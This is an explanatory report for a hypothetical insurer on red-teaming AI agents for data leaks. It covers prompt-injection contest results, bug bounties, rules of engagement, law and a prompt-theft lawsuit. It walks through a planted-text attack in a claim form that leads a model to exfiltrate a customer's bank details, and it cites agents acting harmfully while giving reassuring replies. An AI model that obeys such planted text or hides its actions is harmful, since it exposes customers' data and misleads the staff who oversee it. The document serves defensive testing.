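Gray Swan, a company that runs contests to attack AI models, held one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants succeeded against every model in every kind of task they tried to make it do.

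In the contest's category for leaks of private information, attackers who talked to the agent directly succeeded in 7.8 per cent of sessions, while those who planted text in something the agent would read succeeded in 29.8 per cent. The combined rate was 17.1 per cent. These rates are per session, and a session could include many attempts. Across all categories, about 3.4 per cent of individual attempts succeeded. The direct and indirect attacks had different targets, so planted text was not necessarily four times as effective against the same secret. The difference is still large enough that a test confined to the chat window would miss much of the risk.

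The researchers later replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. One attack per task broke 20 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, and ten per task broke nearly all of them on most models. All of these attacks had already worked on at least one model, so an attacker starting from scratch would need more tries. But attackers share what works, and the insurer should expect some of them to start with a collection like this.

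Models have improved since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest that used only planted text. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that worked through tools such as email (4.82 per cent), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.13 per cent) and coding agents (2.51 per cent).

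Those figures also cover attacks with aims other than leaking data, such as getting the agent to mark an urgent email as read. Most attacks also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply to count as successes. That condition is too strict for the insurer, because a customer's bank details have leaked whether or not the claims handler notices. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. Even the most robust models did so in 1 to 3 per cent.

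In other respects the contest exaggerates the danger. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew which action the agent had to take, and could try again immediately. A fraudster who uploads a claim form does not see the handler's summary and would attract attention by filing fifty claims. But if the insurer rents a model that anyone can use, the fraudster could practise on the same model first.

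Attacks that beat the strongest models were the most likely to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 against each of the other models, with success rates between 44 and 81 per cent. None of the replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. If the insurer wants a small set of attacks to rerun after every update, it should collect them from tests of robust models.

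Results for models released since then vary with the test. TechRepublic reports OpenAI figures showing that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77 per cent of attacks planted in outside content and about 0.05 per cent of direct ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. VentureBeat cautions against ranking companies by such numbers, because some tests use attackers who adapt to each reply and others use fixed lists of known attacks.

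For an insurer that wants to save money, the choice of model greatly affects the risk of a leak. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), researchers planted instructions in technical documents to try to make five models pass on private data. They succeeded in 2 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 5 and 40 per cent with the much older GPT-4o. Three small open models followed most kinds of planted instruction more than 83 per cent of the time.

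Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant failed. He accepts that developers' training has made such attacks much harder, but advises against relying on that training where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. A leak of medical records is irreversible, so the insurer needs controls that work even when the model follows the planted text.

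### One claim form, from upload to theft

Suppose a fraudster who wants Mrs Shah's bank details files a claim for a scratched door and attaches a repair estimate with instructions hidden in white type.

| Step | What happens | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The insurer's website accepts the estimate | A filter might catch the hidden text, but cannot be relied on |
| Summary | A claims handler asks for a summary, and software adds the estimate to the model's input | The same filter |
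| Search | The model follows the hidden text and requests Mrs Shah's claim | Permissions: during a summary, the database tool returns only the claim being summarised |
| Link | The model puts her bank details in the address of an image | A blocked outgoing link: the page loads nothing from outside sites |
| Email | The model instead writes to the fraudster with her details | Human approval: a member of staff reads the message before it goes |

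The permission check has to depend on the task as well as the person. The handler may open any customer's claim, so a tool that checks only the handler's access would return Mrs Shah's claim. Limiting the tool to the current claim is the best of these controls because it protects her details however the attacker gets data out. If handlers need to compare claims to detect fraud, they can use a separate session that does not read attachments from customers.

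Blocking outside links and images stops data from leaking by one route, provided no approved site forwards requests as the Teams address did in EchoLeak. The insurer cannot block every route, because it has to write to claimants and the fraudster is one of them. GitHub had the same problem with its firewall.

A handler approves the letters and emails that must go out. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and the full message, taken from the software that will send it. A summary by the model is not enough, because in many of the attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the agent did something harmful while giving a reassuring reply. Fendley and colleagues warn that an attacker may change a text after someone has approved it, so approval should apply to one fixed version. A handler who approves two hundred letters a day will soon stop reading them closely, but ordinary software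 can help by holding back any letter that contains an account number belonging to someone other than the recipient.

To test this, the team puts a canary in the record of a fictional Mrs Shah, uploads the estimate to the test copy and asks for a summary. The logs show whether the model requested her claim, whether the tool returned the canary, and whether the canary left the system. The team repeats the test with different wordings and hiding places.

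If the model follows none of the planted instructions, the team still does not know whether the other controls work. Fendley and colleagues' tool can test them by replacing the model's output with the harmful request and letting the rest of the software handle it as usual. The insurer's testers can do the same with the request for Mrs Shah's claim, the image and the email, each time switching off every control except the one being tested so that one cannot hide a fault in another. They should repeat these checks whenever someone adds a tool or widens its access, even if the model has not changed.

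## Bringing in outside hackers: open bounties, invited programmes and contests

The insurer can bring in outsiders by offering a bounty to anyone, inviting a chosen few or holding a contest. It can also run a bounty among employees from other departments, who are outsiders to some extent. The format largely determines who takes part and what they look for.

### How an open bounty works

In an open bounty, anyone may test whatever the published policy allows. Someone repeats each reported attack, and if it works, the owner decides how serious the flaw is and pays.

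Anthropic has run a public security bounty on HackerOne since May 2026. Hackers must register with an email address from HackerOne and add their username to every request, which helps Anthropic match its records to their reports. Each report must include a working demonstration and steps to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three working days.

Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once when several flaws have the same cause. These rules keep it from paying repeatedly for one repair, but hackers risk spending a week on a flaw that somebody else reported the day before. Anthropic is already reworking the step at which Claude Code, its programming agent, asks permission to run a command, and warns that it will probably close new reports of ways around that step as duplicates.

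Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to add a warning to its documentation. Guan received $100 for his planted-text attack on Anthropic's code review tool, although Anthropic had rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. A company may evidently pay very little for a report of a serious flaw if it thinks users should protect themselves against it.

Hackers who look for leaks also have to prove a leak without reading anyone's private data. Anthropic tells them to do no more than the proof requires, to keep no data and to leave other people's accounts alone. They can test for a cross-tenant leak with two accounts of their own. Opening two accounts is easy with a free chatbot, but with an insurer it may mean buying a policy, so the insurer should give each hacker two test accounts.

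OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported 14 flaws within 24 hours and an average payment of $1,287.50. The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* later reported about 50 accepted flaws. Even if a different person found each one, about 99 per cent of the more than 4,500 people who signed up had found nothing that OpenAI accepted. The number of sign-ups is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone tested the product.

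An open bounty suits a product that the public already uses and that changes often, because hackers can return to it after each update. It would suit the insurer's customer assistant but not the version for claims staff, which outsiders can't log in to. The insurer also needs enough people to answer the reports. Hale (2026) writes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports.

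### Invited programmes

AI companies mostly exclude jailbreaks from their open bounties. When OpenAI launched its bounty in 2023, it said that problems with its models were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Offering everyone a reward for jailbreaks would also attract many reports of chatbots using rude words.

Companies that do want jailbreak reports usually choose the testers and define success narrowly. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* describes a scheme the company ran with HackerOne in 2024. People with a record of finding jailbreaks applied, and those chosen got access to an unreleased safety system. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

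OpenAI (2026) runs a similar programme for biology. In July it turned a temporary bounty into a permanent private one and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Partial success may earn a smaller sum. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Vetting matters more here than in most bounties because a successful entry may contain the dangerous information that the safeguards are meant to withhold.

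An insurer also has reason to choose its testers carefully when a test could expose real claims. In an invited programme, it can check who the testers are and agree in advance what they may keep. This approach also suits a product that is not yet on sale. The drawback is a smaller and probably less varied group, especially if the insurer picks people for their success with familiar attacks.

### Staff bounties

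In 2024, the business software company Salesforce held a bounty for its own employees to find faults in Agentforce for Developers, an AI tool that helps programmers write code. *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, by Cha, Lugo and Tan of Salesforce, describes the bounty. Salesforce scored the reports for bias, safety and privacy, and gave a security engineer a cash prize for the best one.

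A single prize keeps the cost fixed, but it gives the second-best finder nothing and may discourage people who think a specialist will win. Several of the reports concerned bias, such as the risk that the tool might write code that used customers' gender to predict what they would buy. Salesforce's staff then wrote more test prompts for areas the reports had not covered well, which at a later stage included leaks of sensitive content. Cha and colleagues report that new safeguards cut problematic outputs from adversarial prompts by 90 per cent, but they do not say how many prompts were used or whether the final test used new ones. This matters because safeguards tuned to a fixed set of prompts will usually work better on that set than on new attacks.

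Salesforce also hired an outside firm to attack the tool. Cha and colleagues advise choosing testers who know the customer's field, showing them examples of good and bad test prompts, and reviewing samples of their work before they finish. They also found that a narrow assignment produced more and better results than trying to break everything at once. For the insurer, "find another customer's bank details" is a better assignment than "test the assistant".

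A staff bounty is a cheap first step that the insurer can run before it has written legal terms for outsiders. It should invite not only programmers but also claims handlers and call-centre staff, who know which questions customers ask and may already have seen the assistant reveal too much when answering one.

### Contests

In a contest, the organiser sets the task, supplies a copy of the product and rewards the people who do best. In one common format, capture the flag, contestants prove that an attack works by obtaining the flag, which is a planted string or some other agreed output.

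Snap, the company behind Snapchat, used this format with HackerOne to test its chatbot, My AI, and its Lenses, which alter images. HackerOne's *Snap achieves safer AI red teaming and $1M in bounty milestones* reports that the hackers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and helped Snap refine its safety benchmarks. HackerOne was also celebrating ten years of work with Snap, so the $1 million in the title probably covers Snap's whole bounty programme, including flaws in ordinary software.

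The best-known public contest took place at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023. About 2,200 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and could choose among 21 tasks, including extracting a fake credit card number that the organisers had hidden. NPR reported that one student got the number by telling the chatbot that his name was the card number on file, then asking it what his name was.

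That trick required no technical knowledge, which is the best argument for letting ordinary people take part. But 50 minutes is a short time to attack a product, and most of the participants were attending a hacker conference, so they did not represent the public well.

Gray Swan's contests have become more technical since it opened its Arena, a website for attacking AI models, in September 2024. The most successful early contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the most robust models within about a day. Models have since improved, and the targets are now mostly agents, which take more skill to attack. Fredrikson believes that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack them.

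In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, offering $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants attacked AI agents with planted text, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. The rules required a person to operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone it catches ignoring an agent that does things it shouldn't.

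Contests are good value if the sponsor wants a large number of attacks. Gray Swan's earlier contest on planted text drew 271,588 attempts. If this one drew as many, its prizes would cost about $1.10 per attempt. The sponsor also knows the maximum prize bill in advance, unlike the owner of an open bounty.

But contestants attack whatever earns points. In a contest to extract a planted settlement limit, they have little reason to examine the payment tool. They also work on a simulation, so they won't find the salary file that somebody left on a shared drive. The insurer could use a contest to collect attacks against its test copy and rerun them after each update. It needs an invited programme or a bounty to find mistakes in the live product.

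### What the programmes cover and pay

OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that do not count as ordinary security flaws. It pays for attacks in which planted text makes a user's agent leak that person's sensitive information or take a harmful action. It also pays for model replies that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and for flaws that expose other proprietary OpenAI information. Quinn, reporting for the news site Digit, puts the maximum reward at $7,500.

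0DIN, which is backed by Firefox maker Mozilla, pays for attacks on AI systems in general through its *AI Bug Bounty*. It uses what it learns to build a testing tool, a data feed and detection software, all of which it sells, so a reported attack may end up in products used by companies other than the one whose model it broke. 0DIN does pay for jailbreaks, starting at $500.

| Programme | Leaks that can earn a reward | Jailbreaks | Highest reward |
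|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic security bounty | Data exposed by flaws in infrastructure or code | Excluded; reported to a separate address | The policy gives no maximum |
| OpenAI security bounty | Data or features beyond a user's permissions | Excluded | $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, $100,000 for exceptional ones, up to $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Private data leaked by a hijacked agent; hidden reasoning; other proprietary information | Excluded | $7,500 |
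| OpenAI biology bounty | None | Universal ones only, by invitation | $50,000 |
| 0DIN | System prompts, training data, retrieved documents, other customers' data | Included | $15,000 |

Google and Microsoft also pay for reports of leaks from their AI products. In October 2025 Google opened a separate AI programme that covered the theft of users' private data but excluded jailbreaks. It offered up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. At the time, Microsoft was offering between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in its Copilot assistants.

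The exclusions leave a gap in coverage for leaked secrets. Someone who persuades a model to repeat confidential instructions has not exploited a flaw in the code, and under Anthropic's policy the report would probably count as an issue with the model's responses, which the security bounty does not cover. OpenAI would pay if the reply revealed OpenAI's proprietary information. 0DIN lists a $2,500 bounty for system prompt extraction.

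The insurer can avoid such arguments by defining its scope in terms of the secrets. It could promise to pay for the planted settlement limit or the fictional Mrs Shah's bank details, whether a hacker obtained them by haggling, inserting text in a claim form or exploiting a fault in the login page. Hackers then do not have to guess which department will take responsibility for the problem.

### What raises or lowers a reward

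The size of a bounty depends mostly on how much damage the leak could do. 0DIN pays $2,500 for a system prompt, $5,000 for training data or retrieved documents, and $15,000 for data that leaks from one customer to another. That order is sensible, because a system prompt may contain nothing harmful, while a leak between customers could expose every customer of a service.

OpenAI's reward for reporting a leak can depend on how the attacker got the data, even when the victim loses the same information. Suppose an attacker reads someone's private conversations with ChatGPT. If a fault in OpenAI's access controls made this possible, the report belongs in the security bounty, where an exceptional finding can earn $100,000. If planted text tricked the person's agent into sending the conversations out, the report belongs in the safety bounty, where the maximum announced in March was $7,500. OpenAI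 may move a report between the two programmes, but the difference in rewards may still affect which flaws hackers choose to look for.

OpenAI's safety bounty also requires a hijack to work at least half the time. This spares the company from investigating flukes, but it excludes some attacks that would be well worthwhile for criminals. If planted text succeeds in 2 per cent of cases and reaches 10,000 people's agents, about 200 people lose data.

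The number of attempts also affects whether a report is accepted. Suppose a checker tries the attack ten times and accepts the report after five or more successes. An attack that works half the time will fail this check about 38 per cent of the time, and one that works only 30 per cent of the time will pass about 15 per cent of the time. A programme that uses a threshold like this should publish how many attempts it makes, and making more than ten would be fairer to everyone.

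Hackers also weigh the reward against the work. Suppose a hacker values an hour at $50 and would spend 40 hours looking for a cross-tenant leak, with a one in ten chance of finding one. That time is worth $2,000, so the reward must be at least $20,000 to justify the search. If there is also an even chance that someone else reports the flaw first, the figure doubles to $40,000. An insurer that has already fixed the easy faults may therefore need to raise its rewards to keep people looking.

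Typical payments are much lower. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties between July 2025 and June 2026, or about $970 per report. Its annual report also gives median and average bounties by industry and severity, which the insurer could use as a starting point. HackerOne sells bounty programmes and recommends these figures to owners who want to argue for spending more on bounties, so the insurer should check them against what other companies publish.

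### Hacktron's entry into OpenAI

In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code within 72 hours of finding their first flaw. They describe the attack in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026).

The researchers started with OpenAI's help forum, which runs on Discourse, another company's software. People can sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and the researchers suspected that controlling it would give them a way into those accounts. The forum passed certain uploaded images to a component called libheif. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to examine the installed copy, and it found that some security fixes were missing. They could use a specially made image to make libheif read and write outside its allotted memory, which let them run their own commands on the forum's server.

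A fault in OpenAI's sign-in system then allowed the researchers to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several employees, some of which were connected to other services. Through one employee's Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they could reach the company's internal code. They proved this by proposing a harmless change to the code, and took care not to learn anything sensitive.

The researchers reported the forum flaw through OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd on the morning of 25 July, added the evidence from the employee accounts that afternoon, and stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. The researchers also reported the flaw to Discourse through its HackerOne programme, and Discourse had a fix ready two days later.

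On 1 September OpenAI paid rootxharsh and colleagues $6,500. Its maximum bounty at the time was $100,000, up from $20,000 before March 2025, as reported in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. OpenAI explained that its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the Discourse forum, and that the award was for the fault on its own side. The group thanked the company for its quick response.

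OpenAI had a reason to exclude the forum, since Discourse hosts it and a company cannot simply invite strangers to attack someone else's server. But the sum looks small given what the researchers reached. Without the forum, they might never have shown that the sign-in fault mattered, and a hostile attacker would have ignored the exclusion. If the insurer lets customers sign in to a supplier's website with the same account they use for the assistant, it should arrange a joint test with the supplier, because bounty hunters who respect the scope will never try that route.

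The assistant was dangerous because of how much it was connected to. With an employee's account, the researchers could use whatever that person had linked to it, potentially including email and Slack messages. The attack did not require tricking any of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI raised its rewards two months after the award. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Hackers can now earn up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex. They can still earn $100,000 for an exceptional one, and bonuses for good reports and regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000. The larger ordinary rewards will matter more to most hackers than the new maximum, because exceptional findings are rare.

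Pogorelec says OpenAI aims to encourage independent researchers, and does not connect the change with Hacktron. OpenAI will top up bounties awarded in the 30 days before its announcement, but Hacktron's September award is too old to qualify.

Hacktron did get further work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that on 6 November OpenAI announced that the firm would help it test whether its systems are secure when they connect to outside services. Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced a joint exercise with another security firm, Cathedral, whose researchers will attack OpenAI's defences alongside its own staff. An open bounty can thus show an owner which hackers write careful reports and stop when asked. The owner can then hire them to test the parts that a public bounty has to leave out.

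### Human crowds and AI testers

In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague, the chief executive, says valid AI vulnerability reports grew by 222 per cent over two years, while the number of programmes that cover AI doubled. Her figures suggest that companies are still paying large numbers of people to look for flaws, which HackerOne's business depends on.

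The growth in programmes partly explains the growth in reports. Reports rose to about 3.2 times their earlier number while the number of programmes doubled, so each programme received about 1.6 times as many reports on average. HackerOne also reports a 557 per cent rise in system prompt leaks, but it gives no starting number, and a small category can grow by a large percentage with few extra reports. The rise may also reflect the many new products that have a system prompt to extract, so it does not show that prompts have become easier to obtain.

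The programme count is hard to reconcile with the figures HackerOne published a year earlier. The company then reported 1,121 programmes with AI in scope in 2025, up 270 per cent in a year, which implies about 300 in 2024. Doubling that by 2026 would give about 600, little more than half the 2025 figure. HackerOne may have changed its definition. Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) describes the 1,121 as programmes that either covered AI or had received a valid AI report, which is a broader definition than having AI in scope. The trend is probably upward on any definition, but the exact rate is too uncertain for an insurer to rely on.

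Sprague argues that outside hackers remain valuable because AI is better at finding familiar kinds of flaw than at understanding a business. Her example is a refund process that someone could abuse. Her argument also applies to the haggling attack on the settlement limit, where each of the assistant's answers looks harmless and only someone who understands why a claimant wants the number would see a leak. In HackerOne's survey of 408 researchers, 72 per cent named flaws in business logic as their fastest-growing category.

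Sprague (2026) also argues, in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, that people who all use the same models to hunt for bugs will share the same blind spots. If ten testers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw, at least one of them will find it about 97 per cent of the time. If all ten only run the same model, and it gives them all the same result, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

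But this argument also counts against HackerOne's own researchers, because hackers who rely on the same few models may provide much less variety than their number suggests. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that nearly 90 per cent of the company's researchers use the most advanced models. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports a rapid rise in AI use among people hunting for flaws in WordPress, the website software. Researchers who said they had used AI submitted 16 per cent of the reports to Wordfence's bounty in late November 2025 and about 66 per cent by the following spring.

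There is also evidence that AI now finds more than routine flaws. *we built a hackbot* (2026) describes bounty hunters whose AI agents at first only sped up their work. With Claude 4.6, the agents began to find real bugs by themselves once the hunters had chosen a target and loaded their own instructions. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the vulnerabilities AI discovers let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer, which is among the most serious kinds of software flaw. That figure measures severity, though, and a severe flaw can still be of a familiar kind. It does not show whether an AI tester would notice that seven polite questions reveal a settlement limit.

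The Hacktron attack partly supports both sides. The model found the missing security fixes, a tedious job that people often skip. The researchers had already decided that a help forum was worth attacking, because they had studied how its sign-in worked and guessed where it might lead. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they also used Claude Opus 5 to chain the two flaws together. But the researchers were three specialists, so their success is better evidence for using skilled people with good tools than for using a large crowd.

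Sprague reasonably declines to predict how long the human advantage will last. Her strongest figure is that payments to researchers rose 26 per cent year on year in the first half of 2026, so owners evidently still find reports worth buying. But a bounty pays the same whether a person or a model noticed the flaw, so the payments don't show what the people contributed.

The insurer could find out for its own product by planting a dozen leaks of different kinds in two identical test copies, including one that depends on haggling and one that depends on a wrong permission. An AI tester would attack one copy and an invited group the other, for the same length of time and with the same description of the business. The useful result is the list of leaks that only one side found. If the group finds several that the AI tester missed, the insurer has good reason to keep paying people.

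## Permission, confidentiality and the law

The insurer has to tell testers in writing what they may do, whether it invites ten of them or opens a bounty to everyone. Security professionals call these terms rules of engagement. A tester who opens another customer's claim without permission may break the same laws as a thief, and good intentions are hard to prove afterwards.

### What the rules must settle

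Anthropic publishes fairly thorough rules for its security bounty on HackerOne. The table compares the May 2026 version with rules the insurer might write for its own test.

| Question | Anthropic's security bounty | A possible rule for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| What may testers attack? | Infrastructure and code, but without deceiving staff or disrupting services | The test copy and the live customer assistant, with up to 200 requests an hour |
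| May they attack suppliers? | The permission covers Anthropic's systems; a flaw that another company has to fix may earn $100 | Only suppliers that have agreed in writing, each listed by name |
| What if they see real data? | They must include any accidental access in their report | They report it the same day, with the time and the account they used |
| When must they stop? | Once they have the minimum needed to prove the flaw | At the first canary or the first line of a real record |
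| What may they keep? | No data | Nothing from a real record, including in logs and AI chat histories |
| When may they publish? | After Anthropic confirms in writing | On a date agreed before the test |

Anthropic forbids tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic". This is clear enough for a website but vague for an AI product, because measuring an attack that works once in fifty attempts may take several hundred requests. Testers need to know whether they can send that many, and a stated numerical limit would make this clear.

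A tester who stops at the first real record can't tell whether the fault exposes one customer or a million. The insurer's engineers can work that out from the permissions and logs, so the tester doesn't need to open more files.

Deletion has become harder because most hackers now use AI models in their work. A tester who pastes a leaked reply into a chatbot for analysis has passed Mrs Shah's bank details to another company. The rules should therefore list the AI services that testers may use and require testers to delete their conversations with those services too.

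### What testers may say afterwards

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* imposes stricter terms on the people invited to look for universal jailbreaks, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they took part. Without permission, they may not reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish whatever they submit.

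Some of this secrecy protects the public. The programme looks for jailbreaks that produce detailed information about biological threats, and a variant of a jailbreak may still work after the original has been blocked, perhaps on another company's model. But the agreement also lets Anthropic control what others learn about the results. If the company announced that its safeguards had worked well, a participant who disagreed would need its permission to explain why.

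A narrower agreement would be enough for the insurer. It could keep customers' data, live documents and unrepaired flaws confidential, but let testers disclose the number and kinds of leaks they found after an agreed date. It should also allow testers to warn an affected supplier and to answer a regulator or a court.

### The legal risk to testers

The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to access.

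This distinction suits a locked database better than a chatbot. Customers may type whatever they like, and the model receives their questions in the same block of text as the system prompt. A company could argue that the prompt is off limits because the model was told to keep it secret, but a customer could reply that he only asked a question and the product answered it.

CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges under this law for good-faith security research. IBM's policy (2025) defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test or investigate a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer.

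The department's policy guides only US federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. The policy does not stop a company from suing or bind British prosecutors. Because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover a tester who is looking for biased or dangerous replies.

Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if the person never copies the work. Copyright covers software and perhaps a long system prompt, so a company might argue that its login page or output filter is such a measure. The Librarian of Congress considers exemptions every three years. One protects good-faith security research, but in 2024 the Librarian rejected a proposed exemption for research on generative AI.

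The most likely penalty for a tester usually comes from the terms of service. AI companies commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, and can close an offender's account without going to court. A researcher who needs that account then has to stop work. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found that no major developer of foundation models (large general-purpose models) offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection, and that developers' policies often discouraged them.

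### What a safe harbour covers

A safe harbour is an owner's promise not to take legal action against testers who keep to the rules. Anthropic makes this promise to people who act in good faith, but reserves the right to decide who has done so. GitHub adds a limited exemption for testers whose research breaks certain site policies. It won't give a tester's name to another affected company without the tester's written permission, and it passes on the substance of a report only if that company first promises not to sue.

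HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* offers owners two standard statements, one for conventional security research and one for research on AI systems. HackerOne (2026) introduced the AI version in January, arguing that legal ambiguity slows responsible research. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to protect people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as conventional flaws. The insurer should adopt both, because a claimant who reaches the settlement limit by haggling has not broken into anything, and a lawyer could dispute whether he was researching a "security flaw".

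The owner of an AI product can give up only its own claims against a tester. If a tester uses the assistant to get into a supplier's document store, the supplier can still sue. Anyone whose medical details the tester reads can still object. A prosecutor can still bring charges, although the owner's written permission would make it much harder to prove that the access was unauthorised.

A safe harbour also does not settle whether a successful test counts as a data breach. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws are unclear on this, and suggests that a comprehensive statement authorising the research may help to distinguish testing from a breach. The insurer shouldn't rely on such a statement being enough. British data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours from discovering a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The insurer should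 choose before the test who will decide whether to notify the regulator, since a report could arrive outside working hours. If testers reach only fictional customers' data, there is no personal data breach to report.

### When a prompt or a file is a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. British and EU law use a similar test.

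The insurer's supplier price list would probably qualify, because repair firms could profit from seeing each other's prices. The settlement limit might qualify too. A system prompt that only sets a polite tone has little value to anyone. Mrs Shah's claim is confidential because privacy law protects it, whether or not a competitor would pay for it.

The insurer could have trouble meeting the requirement for reasonable measures if it put the settlement limit in the prompt of a public chatbot. OWASP advises against treating a system prompt as a secret, and researchers have been extracting prompts for years. A defendant could argue that it was unreasonable to give the number to a chatbot that every claimant can use. The insurer could reply that the law requires reasonable protection, not perfect protection, and point to its filters, logs and terms of service. Its case would be stronger if ordinary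 software held the number and the model never received it.

An owner that invited strangers, without confidentiality terms, to extract a real trade secret would weaken its claim to have protected the secret. Using made-up values planted for the test avoids this problem, because nobody can misappropriate a settlement limit that an insurer invented.

Trade secret law protects secrets only against improper means. US law counts theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper, but allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product is made by examining it. Extracting a prompt could count as either improper means or reverse engineering. Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge As Path For Cos. To Protect AI Works* points out that a system built to respond to requests can reveal confidential information in its responses.

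### OpenEvidence's claim that prompt injection was theft

OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI product answers doctors' medical questions, sued its Canadian rival Pathway Medical in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get around the limits on non-medical use, then made dozens of prompt injection attacks to learn how the product worked. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, identifies the system prompt as one of the "crown jewels" that OpenEvidence said Pathway had stolen.

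In addition to its trade-secret claim, OpenEvidence's complaint alleged computer misuse, breach of contract, unfair competition and a violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. One set of conversations with a chatbot therefore led to claims under almost every law that worries testers.

The alleged impersonation made this a relatively favourable case for OpenEvidence. Lying about one's identity to obtain access looks like misrepresentation, whatever a court thinks of the prompts that followed. A customer who used his own account and asked for the instructions would be doing something much closer to reverse engineering. A ruling for OpenEvidence might therefore have offered little guidance on that customer's case.

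The suit ended without a ruling. OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025 after Doximity, a company it was already suing over similar allegations, bought Pathway. Because OpenEvidence dropped the suit without prejudice, it can raise the claims again, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that it planned to do so in the Doximity case. OpenEvidence then settled a third suit, against Veracity Health.

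Doximity asked the judge in September 2025 to dismiss the case against it, accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts to "stifle fair competition". The parties were still in dispute that November, when two rivals accused OpenEvidence of a campaign of harassment and defamation (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, 2025). The end of the Pathway case does not give testers permission to extract prompts or give owners proof that extraction is theft.

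### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic
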